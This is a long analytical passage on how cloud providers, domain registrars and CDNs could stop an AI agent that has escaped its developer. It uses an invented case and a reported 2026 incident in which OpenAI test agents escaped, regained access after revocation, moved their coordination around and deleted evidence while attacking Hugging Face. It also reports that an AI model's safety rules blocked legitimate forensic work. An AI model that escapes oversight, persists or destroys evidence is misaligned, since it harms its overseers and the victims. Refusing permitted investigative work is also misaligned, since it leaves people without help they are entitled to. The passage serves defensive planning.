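Kimpson and colleagues, like Gargiulo and Kulp, designed their methods for inspectors who do not trust the company running the data center. A cloud provider responding to an emergency is in a better position, because it owns the equipment and suspects only the customer. It has billing records of the hours rented and can often collect readings from each machine without a special probe. But it has far more customers to watch. A classifier that is wrong 3 percent of the time will misjudge about 300 of every 10,000 harmless customers.

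More importantly, knowing whether a customer is training or running a model would not reveal the escaped agent in the invented case. An agent that rents GPUs mainly to keep itself running would be doing inference, as many legitimate customers do. The techniques might help if the agent tried to train a successor, or if the developer had reported the escape and the provider wanted to narrow down a list of suspicious accounts.

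### Isolating the workload, step by step

Once a provider has found the right account, it can choose how much of the customer's activity to stop. The narrowest measure is usually to revoke credentials, which are the keys, passwords and tokens that let a person or program control a cloud account. The invented agent could then no longer rent more machines or open files in the account, but its existing GPUs would keep running. Every other program using the same credentials would also stop working, which might include the hospital firm's software if the reseller had carelessly given both customers the same key.

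Revoking an agent's credentials does not keep it out if it has another way in. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials after they took control of an internal service that supplies software packages. Two weeks later, agents in a separate test regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

The next step is to block traffic, either to particular addresses or altogether. The agent would lose contact with its coordinating server, and a complete block would also stop it from attacking anyone or copying itself to another company's machines. The machines stay on, so investigators can still examine their memory. A complete block also cuts off everyone who depends on the customer's service, while a partial block does less harm but lets the agent look for a route that is still open. An agent might also notice the block and start deleting files, so the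 provider should be ready to copy the machines as soon as it cuts them off.

A snapshot copies a machine's disk at a particular moment. It does not stop the agent, and the customer may not notice it. It also leaves out the contents of memory, which may include encryption keys, recent instructions and the running model, so investigators need to capture these separately before anyone turns off the machine. The copies can be dangerous, because the provider now holds a customer's private data and perhaps a complete copy of an AI model that has already escaped once. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the models involved to restricted storage, removed the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

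Stopping the machines ends the computation and erases anything held only in memory. On some clouds, it also erases data on the machines' temporary local disks. A university laboratory that the provider had mistaken for an agent would lose any work done since its last save, and might have to wait for free GPUs to restart. Many customers set their accounts to replace failed machines automatically. Unless the provider turns this off, it may stop 200 machines and find new ones running a few minutes later.

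Suspending the whole account also stops machines that the provider has not yet connected with the emergency, which helps when it does not know how far an agent has spread. But it does the most collateral damage because it stops unrelated machines too. Google Cloud's suspension of Railway, for example, harmed Railway's customers.

In the invented case, the cloud company's best course would probably be to block the 200 machines' outside connections, revoke the agent's credentials, copy the disks and memory, and then stop the machines while leaving the rest of the account alone. It could do this only if it knew which machines were the agent's. If only the reseller knew, and nobody answered at three in the morning, the cloud company would have to choose between waiting and switching off the hospital software.

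Preserving evidence matters because a provider usually acts before it understands what has happened. Investigators may need the preserved evidence to find out which model was running, whom it harmed and whether it had copied itself elsewhere, and a wrongly suspended customer may need it to prove its innocence. Cutting off access can also affect evidence in an unrelated case. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, Microsoft's restrictions on Israeli security agencies are reportedly complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks, who has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The account is second-hand, and the court may see the matter differently.

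### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI had two chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face in July 2026. On June 27, a security tool alerted it to unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked some of the routes they had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents reached the public internet the next day.

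From July 9 to July 13, the agents stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They also took over an application that a customer of Modal Labs, a computing company, had put on the internet. Modal says the application was designed to run code from anyone and did not require a login, and that Modal's own platform and other customers were unaffected. *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, blamed vulnerable code written by the customer.

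On July 9 the activity was still "contained to a third-party sandbox", an isolated space for running code, according to Hugging Face's online replay of the attack. OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and July 13. Modal or its customer therefore had about two days to shut down the sandbox before the most serious damage.

Modal would first have had to realize that something was wrong. It could see its customer's account and the machines the application was using, but the application was meant to run strangers' code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents moved their coordination between public services, so closing the application might not have ended the attack. Organization 1 had a similar problem because the agents were using a genuine customer's credentials.

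There appears to be no public evidence that Modal, Organization 1 or any other outside provider detected the agents or suspended anything during the attack. OpenAI said in late July that its agents had broken into four accounts at four services and that it would notify the services' owners directly (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). If the owners had already noticed, they had not said so publicly.

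Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out serious signals from routine security data. The company revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Providers that want to act as first responders would need the same arrangement.

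Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its own systems. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If Organization 1 had noticed the agents earlier and deleted the account, the two companies would have lost one of their best clues.

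Evidence held by outsiders was just as important for working out what the agents had done. On July 27, the company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. They reconstructed these from the agents' logs on a sandbox the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's records. A provider that wiped such a sandbox to remove an intruder would destroy that evidence.

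Hugging Face used AI to analyze the logs in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A cloud company that plans to use AI in an emergency would benefit from testing beforehand whether its chosen model's safety rules will block the work.

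Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents tried to delete evidence of their work. Some of it remained unnoticed on a public web service for more than two months, until outside researchers found it in September.

OpenAI needed more than a week to shut down everything connected with the incident, although it owned the models and ran the tests. On July 20 it stopped the cybersecurity test, began cutting its research systems off from the internet, and arranged to preserve and then remove the public files in the Organization 1 account. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every workload using the same family of models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the main model involved. On July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which was still running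 but had been receiving little traffic. A cloud provider would have even more trouble spotting such a checkpoint, since it normally has no list of its customers' models, and it could do nothing about a copy on another company's machines.

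## How registrars and registries suspend domain names

A cloud company can act only on copies of an AI agent that run on its own machines. But if the copies use a domain name to find each other, the registrar that sold the name or the registry that runs its ending (such as .com) can suspend it, which affects every copy that relies on the name, wherever it runs. Registrars and many registries have contracts with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. The contracts require them to act against some kinds of abuse, but the drafters did not have AI agents in mind.

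### What happens when a name goes on hold

Every domain name has at least one status code, a label in the registry's database that shows what can and cannot happen to the name. A registrar suspends a name by adding the code clientHold, and a registry does so by adding serverHold. Afnic, the .fr registry, explains that "client" means the registrar, which is the registry's customer.

Under both codes, the registry stops publishing the name's delegation, the record that tells other computers which name servers to ask for the name's numerical address. *EPP status reason product paper*, from Nominet, the company that runs .uk, states this as an absolute rule for clientHold.

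The clientHold and serverHold codes differ in how easily the owner can get a mistake corrected. A registrar can remove its own clientHold, but it has to ask the registry to lift a serverHold, which can take longer, according to Hosting Chilli's *How do I interpret domain status set by registrar*.

A suspended name stops working at different times in different places. Most programs look up names through a resolver, a server that finds addresses and stores the answers for a limited time to avoid repeating lookups. Suppose the registrar in the invented case puts the agent's .com name on hold at 14:00 on Monday, the registry publishes the change at 14:05, and resolvers may store the name's address for one hour and its delegation for 48 hours. Actual storage times vary between names and resolvers.

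- A resolver that has never looked up the name gets no address from 14:05 onward.
- A resolver that looked it up at 13:50 on Monday still has the address until 14:50. It then asks the name servers it remembers, which still answer because the hold does not affect them. This can continue until 13:50 on Wednesday, when the stored delegation expires, and the last address it obtained could stay in use for up to another hour.
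- If the company that runs the name servers also deletes the agent's records at 14:00 on Monday, the second resolver loses the address at 14:50 that day.

The same action by the registrar could therefore take effect in five minutes or two days. CDNs often run their customers' name servers, so a registrar that alerts the CDN may shorten the delay considerably.

### What keeps working

Computers normally look up a domain name only when they open a connection, so an existing link between the agent's GPUs and its coordinating server would stay open after the hold, possibly for days. The agent could also save the server's numerical address and connect to it directly. Even a saved CDN address might work, because a CDN uses the name in the visitor's request to select which site to deliver, and it would keep accepting the suspended name until its operator removed the customer.

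Suspending one domain name would leave the agent's others working, including any it had bought from another registrar. An agent that had prepared for the loss of one name might switch to another in seconds.

A hold is much more disruptive for the owner of a legitimate site. It stops email to the domain and disables every subdomain, such as *shop.example.com*, because a registrar or registry can act only on the whole name. If the agent had hijacked one page of a hospital's website, suspending the hospital's domain would cut its patients and staff off from the site while the agent moved elsewhere.

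### What ICANN's contracts require

ICANN has one standard contract for registrars and another for registries of generic endings, such as .org and .shop. Amendments that took effect on April 5, 2024 require both registrars and these registries to act against abuse of the domain name system, or DNS abuse. Before then, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse, but their contract did not explicitly require them to stop it.

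ICANN's *Advisory*, its guidance on the amendments, gives these definitions of DNS abuse:

- Malware is software that runs on a device without the user's consent and disrupts the device, gathers sensitive information or gains access to private computer systems.
- A botnet is a collection of internet-connected computers that malware has infected and that a remote attacker can command.
- Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information, for instance through a copy of a bank's login page.
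- Pharming means secretly redirecting people to a fraudulent site.
- Spam counts only when it delivers one of the other four.

A registrar must act when it has "actionable evidence", meaning that the information readily available to it is enough to reasonably decide that someone is using the name for DNS abuse. If a report is incomplete, the registrar must still investigate and consider information it can reasonably obtain, such as the customer's account activity and the content of the reported page. Registrars must also publish an email address or a form that anyone can use to report abuse without logging in.

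The registrar must then "promptly" take the steps reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. It may choose a milder measure than suspension and should consider the likely collateral damage. A registry has a lighter duty and must either act itself or send the evidence to the registrar.

ICANN sets no deadline because cases differ too much, but its guidance includes examples of acceptable responses:

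| Case | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day-old name used for a fake bank login | Registrar suspends the name | Within two business days of the report |
| Phishing on one subdomain of a car dealership's established site | Registrar asks the owner to remove it | Within three business days of the report |
| Malware on one page of a legitimate site | Registry alerts the registrar and sets a deadline | Within three hours of confirming the abuse |
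| Names generated by a botnet's software, reported by police | Registry redirects existing names and creates the missing ones | Within six hours of confirming the abuse |

Companies may take longer in similar cases, and ICANN expects them to act faster when harm is imminent. But a registrar that followed the first example could receive a report on Friday evening and suspend the name on Tuesday, when an escaped agent might no longer need it.

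### Does an AI agent's domain count as DNS abuse?

In the invented case, the agent has rented its machines and coordinates them through its own domain. The definition of malware depends on whether the device's user consented, and the user of a rented machine is arguably the renter, here the agent. The cloud company never agreed to host an escaped AI system, but it is the machine's owner, not its user. Without malware, the rented machines are not a botnet either. The registrar would probably have no contractual duty to suspend the name, even if the AI developer had proved that it did not control the agent.

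The answer would change if the agent broke into a university's computers and ran its own software there. The software would meet the malware definition, and if the agent controlled it through the .com name, the infected machines would probably be a botnet. The 2021 botnet definition mentions a "remote attacker" and does not require the attacker to be human. If the agent got in with a stolen password, only read files and installed nothing, the intrusion would be harder to classify.

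An AI agent might also be using a domain that belongs to somebody else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 moved their coordination between public services whose domains many innocent people also used. ICANN advises against suspending a legitimate domain if its owner or hosting company can remove the abuse.

Registrars can suspend names even when ICANN does not require it, because their own terms usually forbid more than the five kinds of DNS abuse. GoDaddy and Google relied on their own rules when they stopped serving the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer in 2017. Courts can also order suspensions, and Microsoft has used court orders against botnets. In an AI emergency, the registrar's terms would probably matter more than ICANN's contract until the AI agent attacked someone.

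Proving that a domain is being misused may be the larger difficulty. A registrar can check a phishing page by visiting it, but a coordinating server may show visitors nothing, and the registrar doesn't see traffic to the domain. It would need evidence from the AI developer, a victim or the cloud company. The cloud company might be able to identify the domain if the agent's machines had looked it up through the company's own resolver.

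### How ICANN enforces the duties

ICANN investigates whether registrars and registries have met their duties and can end the contract of one that fails to correct a breach, but it does not suspend domain names itself. Between April 5, 2024 and December 5, 2025, it opened 463 investigations under the new rules and issued four formal notices of breach, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). These cases led directly to action against more than 22,000 malicious names.

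*ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary by the registrar NiceNIC of figures ICANN released on June 2, 2026, gives totals of nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 domain names over the first two years of enforcement. About 66 percent of the investigations led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8 percent led to steps that disrupted it.

The largest effect that ICANN reports came from changing one registry's procedures. After ICANN's first notice of breach, the registry used new systems to detect and act against more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months. This suggests that good automated detection matters more than complaints about single names, though it also suggests that the registry had been missing many malicious names.

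From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints against registrars and rejected 97 percent of them as invalid or outside its scope. Most of them alleged fraud or infringement of trademarks and copyright. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN on the same day, before the registrars had time to investigate. A genuine warning about an AI agent could easily get lost among reports like these if its sender had no direct contact at the registrar.

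ICANN's newer public data separates allegations from complaints that its staff consider actionable, but CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* points out that this is not enough to show whether enforcement has become more effective. In April 2026, ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* proposed reviewing companies that have concentrated abuse or respond slowly, without waiting for a complaint.

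### Checking a customer's other domain names

Under the current rules, a registrar that finds one malicious name does not have to check whether the same customer has others. An attacker with 50 names might lose them one at a time, as people report them.

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body that makes policy for generic endings, began work on this problem in December 2025. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on August 18, contains eight preliminary recommendations. Under these, a registrar with actionable evidence against one name would have to investigate associated names, using clues such as a shared account, similar spelling or the same name servers. This would not apply if the first name belonged to an innocent owner whose site had been hijacked.

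In the hypothetical case, this could help the registrar find the agent's reserve names if the agent had bought them from that registrar. The proposal does not require registrars to check with each other. It also excludes predictions of future abuse as a trigger, so a warning that the agent was about to attack would not be enough. Some members of the working group wanted a fixed deadline, but most preferred to keep the existing wording, "promptly".

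The proposal warns registrars not to assume that names sold through the same reseller have the same owner. If the invented agent and the hospital-software firm had bought their names through one reseller, a careless registrar might wrongly conclude that both names belonged to the same owner.

These proposals are not binding yet. The working group was due to start reviewing responses at the ICANN87 meeting in Bali after a 40-day comment period, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. The GNSO Council and ICANN's board would then have to approve a final report. In a June 2026 presentation, the NCSG, which represents noncommercial internet users at ICANN, expected that report by June 2027, but the initial report came out about six months ahead of the schedule it gave.

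A second project, on automated access to registration systems, has not started its main work. This access lets a customer's software register many names without a person filling in forms, and it would also suit an AI agent.

### Blocking the names of the Conficker worm

Registries have also blocked names before an attacker could register them, as they did with Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Infected computers used an algorithm to generate domain names and tried them until they found one that the worm's creators had registered, then got new instructions from it. Defenders had to block every generated name, because the creators needed only one to work.

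The defenders had seen a botnet use generated domain names before. In November 2008, internet companies cut off McColo, a hosting company that controlled many machines sending spam, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*. Machines in one of the affected botnets, Srizbi, then began looking for their controllers at generated names. Researchers worked out the algorithm and blocked the names in advance.

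Early versions of the Conficker worm used a list of 250 domain names, according to the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010). Security companies, registrars, researchers and the operators of the eight top-level domains the worm then used coordinated through a mailing list set up on January 28, 2009. Blocking names at the registry was more efficient and much cheaper than buying them, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009).

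On March 4, investigators discovered a version of the Conficker worm that would start generating 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings on April 1, or about 1.5 million in a month. ICANN's staff contacted the affected registries one by one (Microsoft, *The Story of Conficker, part 3*, 2009). Afilias, which ran several endings, told InternetNews that it had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass one million within the year (*Conficker*).

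Blocking the domain names made it harder for the worm's authors to reach the infected computers but did not remove the worm. A version released in February 2009 still updated nearly one million machines, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*. A later version let infected computers exchange instructions directly, so it no longer depended on domain names.

The method works only against names that defenders can predict. They could calculate Conficker's names because every infected computer carried the same algorithm. An AI agent could instead send its copies new names as needed, in messages that look like ordinary traffic. If the agent used a fixed list or formula, investigators might find it in a captured copy, which is another reason for cloud companies to preserve the machines they stop.

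### Permission to break the rules

Mass blocking can put a registry in breach of its ICANN contract, which ordinarily does not let it create domain names on its own account. On October 1, 2009, ICANN introduced the Expedited Registry Security Request, which let a registry facing a present or imminent security incident ask, before or after acting, to be excused from a particular contract term. The exemption lasted only as long as the registry needed to respond, according to ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process*. The request gave the registry no new technical power and did not oblige anyone to help.

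In a letter to registries, Fessenden (2022) explained that ICANN had opened the service to registrars in August 2021 and renamed it the Security Response Waiver. She wrote that registries had often used it with law enforcement to disrupt botnets, some with hundreds of thousands of infected devices. ICANN commits to answering applications within 15 calendar days, according to internetnews.me. A registry can act first and apply afterward, so it does not have to wait for an answer during an AI emergency. A registrar does not need a waiver to put one name on hold.

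Registries can also redirect a malicious name to a server that investigators control, a technique called sinkholing. Infected computers keep trying to contact the name, which reveals their addresses. ICANN's *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* recommends sinkholing to identify victims. In the invented case, it might show investigators where unknown copies of the agent were running, while a simple hold would stop those copies from connecting. But the agent might realize that the server was fake, and investigators would need to make sure the server didn't accidentally give it anything useful.

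### Trusted notifiers

A trusted notifier is an organization whose reports a registry or registrar has agreed to prioritize because it considers them reliable. In 2016, for example, the registry Donuts made such an agreement with the Motion Picture Association of America about websites devoted to large-scale piracy. The registry usually still makes the final decision, but it has less to check.

Under ICANN's guidance, actionable evidence can come from a registry's "trusted or recognized sources" as well as from law enforcement. A government AI safety institute or an AI developer's security team might be a suitable notifier, since either could recognize an escaped agent better than a registrar's staff could. The registrar would need to decide in advance how to verify who sent a message. Otherwise, an AI agent able to imitate a trusted notifier could get its targets' domains suspended.

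Acting quickly on a notifier's request also increases the harm if the notifier is wrong, and the domain's owner may have no obvious way to appeal. The CircleID article *Looking ahead* argues that ICANN should build human rights safeguards into its new policy as more regulators turn to domain suspensions. A registry could reduce the risk by letting a suspension expire after a day or two unless the notifier supplies fuller evidence.

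### Country-code registries

The abuse rules that ICANN imposes apply only to generic endings such as .com. Country registries, such as .de for Germany and .uk for the United Kingdom, follow national law and their own policies. Many use the same status codes, so they can suspend names in the same way, but ICANN can't penalize them for refusing. An AI agent that lost its .com name could move to a country ending whose registry had different rules, or no one on duty at night.

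The Conficker worm showed how unevenly registries can respond. *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) found that 46 percent of the country-code registries surveyed had set up monitoring and 32 percent had blocked names or registered them for research institutions. About 61 percent had heard about the worm from ICANN, 39 percent from the media, and none from national authorities. A company or agency trying to coordinate registries in an AI emergency would have to contact them directly, as ICANN did in 2009.

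### How quickly names come down

Little public evidence shows how long registrars and registries take to act. ICANN's figures of two and three business days are examples, not averages, and its enforcement figures cover the number of domain names and investigations but not response times. The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* describes a project to measure how quickly registrars and registries deal with phishing and malware under the 2024 rules.

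Even good figures on phishing would be an uncertain guide to an AI emergency. Phishing is common enough for registrars to have routines for it, and researchers can measure response times from when a fake page appears on a public blocklist. For an agent's coordination domain, much of the delay would come earlier, while somebody worked out which name the agent was using and persuaded the registrar that it mattered. Registrars could run drills, sending a test report at night or on a weekend and timing how long it takes to reach a person authorized to suspend the name.

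## Cloudflare's removal of the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Like registrars, CDNs can cut off a website without a court order. Between 2017 and 2022 Cloudflare, a US company that runs one of the largest CDNs, did this to three well-known sites because of what people had published on them. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained his reasons each time, so the decisions are unusually well documented.

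Cloudflare delivered the three sites' pages and absorbed distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many machines until it fails, but it did not host the sites. Its service also hides which company hosts a site, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*.

### The Daily Stormer, August 2017

The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, published an article slandering Heather Heyer, who died opposing far-right protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia. After a public outcry, the registrar GoDaddy dropped the site, and Google and the software company Zoho also refused to serve it, according to Marzouk's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*. GoDaddy gave the owners 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. The refusals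 pushed the site onto the dark web, which is accessible only with special software.

Cloudflare acted on August 16, later the same week. It stopped delivering and protecting the site and stopped answering lookups of its domain names.

Cloudflare's terms let it terminate users at its sole discretion. Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. Removing the site for that reason protected the company's reputation and had little to do with danger to anyone. Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope* reports that Prince told his staff he had woken up "in a bad mood" and decided to throw the site off the internet, and added that nobody should have that power.

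Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was uneasy that dropping the Daily Stormer helped hackers, who had been the first to request it so that they could attack the site. He also expected the decision to make it harder to refuse governments that wanted other sites removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decisions by Cloudflare and other companies to drop the site a dangerous precedent (Morris, 2017, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*).

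The Daily Stormer soon returned through a Cloudflare competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process. Prince acknowledged in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that two years later the site was still online and its operators were boasting that it had more readers than ever.

### 8chan, August 2019

In August 2019 a gunman killed at least 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently 20 minutes after posting a manifesto on 8chan, a largely unmoderated message board. Nearly two days later, Cloudflare announced that it would drop 8chan, according to *Cloudflare Ditches 8chan. What Happens Now?* (Newman, 2019). The announcement came on Sunday evening and took effect at midnight Pacific time, so the board's owners had only hours to prepare.

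Cloudflare acted quickly if one counts from the El Paso shooting, dropping 8chan two days later. But Prince wrote that nearly the same thing had happened on 8chan before the Christchurch mosque shootings in March of that year, and that the suspect in a synagogue shooting in Poway, California, had also posted there.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he removed 8chan because it was "lawless by design" and had directly inspired killings. He conceded that it might not have broken the letter of the law. He also predicted that it would find another provider, as the Daily Stormer had, and it did. He wrote that Cloudflare had solved its own problem but not the internet's.

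### The policy of August 31, 2022

Kiwi Farms was a forum whose members organized harassment of transgender people, feminists and others. They published victims' home addresses and made false emergency calls to send armed police there, a practice called swatting. On August 5, 2022, police in London, Ontario, went to the home of Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian streamer and transgender activist, after a false report that she was planning killings. On August 22 she began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

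Cloudflare responded on August 31 without naming Kiwi Farms. Prince and Starzak, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, divided its services into three groups. (Alissa Starzak was the company's head of public policy.)

- **Hosting.** Where Cloudflare itself stores the content, it may remove anything it believes is illegal or harmful, including malware and servers that control it. It tries to act narrowly, so it would not automatically cut off a shopping platform with millions of customers because one of them broke the rules.
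- **Security services.** Cloudflare ends attack protection for customers under sanctions and for content that is illegal in the United States, such as child sexual abuse material. It also follows court orders, usually only in the country that issued them. Otherwise it keeps protecting the site.
- **Core internet services.** Cloudflare generally fights even court orders against services such as domain name lookups, because it can't easily limit a restriction there to one country.

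Prince and Starzak compared security services to a telephone line, which the phone company does not disconnect because a customer says awful things. Their practical reason was that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more requests to remove protection from human rights organizations, often quoting Cloudflare's own justification. The company concluded that courts and legislatures, rather than Cloudflare, should make these decisions.

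### The reversal on September 3

Three days later, 12 days after the campaign began, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms and showed its visitors a block page. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Prince wrote that specific threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had spent two weeks reporting possible crimes and threats to police in several countries, but investigations there were moving more slowly than the risk was growing.

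Prince insisted that the policy of August 31 still applied and that nobody should treat the Kiwi Farms block as a precedent. In hindsight, he thought Cloudflare could properly have waited for legal process before removing the Daily Stormer and 8chan. He wanted a way for infrastructure providers to work quickly with legal authorities when lives are in danger, but none existed, so Cloudflare decided alone. He also feared that the block might make users feel isolated and attacked, and that they might lash out.

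Joshua Moon, who ran Kiwi Farms, denied that there was an emergency. He said the forum had never had a violent incident and that the story looked like a lie to save face, according to Associated Press' *Anti-trans stalkers on harassment site Kiwi Farms got so bad* (2022). The same report noted that some people the forum had targeted had died by suicide. In a statement reproduced by the blog Initial Charge (2022), Moon complained that Cloudflare had acted without discussion and sent only a vague notice, and said that no police force had contacted him. That does not disprove Cloudflare's account, since police could have been investigating individual members without telling him. But Cloudflare did not publish the threats, so outsiders could not check its judgment. It also did not say what would have to change for it to lift the block.

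Other critics thought the company had waited far too long. Platformer agreed that infrastructure companies should usually stay out of disputes over content, but argued that Cloudflare should have recognized an organized harassment campaign much earlier. Leaving such decisions to others had also helped Cloudflare keep customers and avoid controversy. Under Platformer's approach, a pattern of harm would be enough to drop a site, whereas Cloudflare waited until it thought somebody might be about to die. Platformer's test would have protected Sorrenti sooner, but would have required Cloudflare to judge many more sites.

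### What happened to the forum

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a study by researchers at the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, measured the effect on Kiwi Farms. The researchers had already been collecting the forum's public posts, about 10.1 million by 59,200 active users since 2013. They added 525,000 Telegram messages, estimates of visits to six of the forum's web addresses, and posts on a rival site. Using data from July to December 2022, they compared activity before and after Cloudflare dropped the forum on September 3.

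| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| August 23 | DDoS attack | Posts fell by about 35 percent and recovered the next day |
| September 3 | Cloudflare blocked the site | Posts fell by about 20 percent; the forum stayed up on a .ru address |
| September 5 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian protection company, dropped it | The .ru address went down and activity fell sharply |
| September 18 | All its addresses were unavailable | No activity for about a week |
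| September 27 | The operator restored it | It ran steadily for about a month |
| October 23 | Zayo, a major network company, blocked it | Another silent week |
| October 30 | It came back again | Activity settled at about half its earlier level |

Cloudflare's decision alone had less effect than the later refusals, and it brought the forum publicity, with worldwide search interest rising sevenfold. Moon seems to have prepared DDoS-Guard as a replacement in advance, since the Associated Press found that someone had registered the .ru domain on July 12, well before the campaign began. Internet providers had already taken the forum offline for two days in late August by discarding its traffic, but the week-long outage in September came only after several companies had refused to serve it. Many users moved to Telegram during the outage but came back quickly.

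By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits on Kiwi Farms had fallen by about half. Most of the loss was among casual users, of whom about 87 percent left, while about half of the most active members stayed. Nearly 1,500 newcomers arrived, and for their first two weeks their posts scored at least twice as high for toxicity as before. The campaigners lost interest within weeks.

The study compares the months before and after September 3, so it can't fully separate Cloudflare's effect from that of the DDoS attacks and the other companies' decisions. Cloudflare acted to save lives, but Vu and colleagues measured activity on the forum, not harm to the people its members targeted, and had no data on whether offline harassment fell.

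They doubted that courts could have done better. An official who had to get a new order each time the forum moved would take months to do what the companies did in hours. But the companies failed too, because the operator was skilled and determined and nobody arrested or otherwise stopped him. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how the operator rebuilt the forum on his own servers in different countries and wrote his own protection against DDoS attacks. He also asked users to complain to the network companies that had blocked the forum, and said that by January 2023 none of the largest was still blocking it. Kiwi Farms stayed up during the Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025, which took X and ChatGPT offline for several hours.

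### Cloudflare's policy in 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare does not appear to have turned the Kiwi Farms decision into a written emergency rule. In the July 2026 version of *Our approach to abuse*, it still argues that using security services to deal with abuse is ineffective and can make the internet less secure. In *Too big to care?* (2024), Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, had urged Cloudflare to review its policies.

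Cloudflare's main recent changes concern programs that visit its customers' sites. In July 2026 it began sorting AI crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, into search, agent and training crawlers. From September 15, its default settings for new domains block agent and training crawlers on pages with advertising (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules*, 2026). In October it announced that it would continuously check whether the bots it has verified respect site owners' preferences, because a bot whose identity is known may still behave badly (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). These controls might keep an escaped AI agent off some websites, but they would not help Cloudflare decide when to stop serving a customer that turned out to be an escaped agent.

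### What carries over to an AI emergency

Switching off the service was quick in all three cases. In 2017 Prince told his legal team what he was going to do and had the abuse staff stop the service. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company decided whether to act. To avoid that delay in an AI emergency, a CDN would need to have already chosen its test and who applies it.

Cloudflare's reasoning in September 2022 offers a starting point for such a test. It had evidence of specific threats, believed they were imminent, and had already told the police, who could not act in time. But a "threat to human life" is too narrow a ground for many AI emergencies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did serious damage but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't put a life in danger. A CDN could use a broader ground, such as an ongoing intrusion that the AI developer confirms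 it can't stop. Setting an end date for the block and recording the evidence would also help, since Moon had neither an explanation he could test nor a way to get the block lifted.

In the invented case, the agent's coordinating server is hosted elsewhere and only uses Cloudflare's CDN. Under its policy, Cloudflare would therefore treat it as a security customer, which it normally protects until a court or the law requires otherwise. If the agent had used Cloudflare's own hosting products to control malware, the company could remove it under its hosting rules.

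Ordinary abuse procedures could help the agent. Cloudflare usually passes complaints to the website's owner or hosting company, which makes sense when the owner is a shop with a hacked page. Here the owner is the agent, so the complaint would warn it. Notice periods would also warn it, such as the day GoDaddy gave the Daily Stormer or the two weeks the registrar DreamHost gave Kiwi Farms in 2021.

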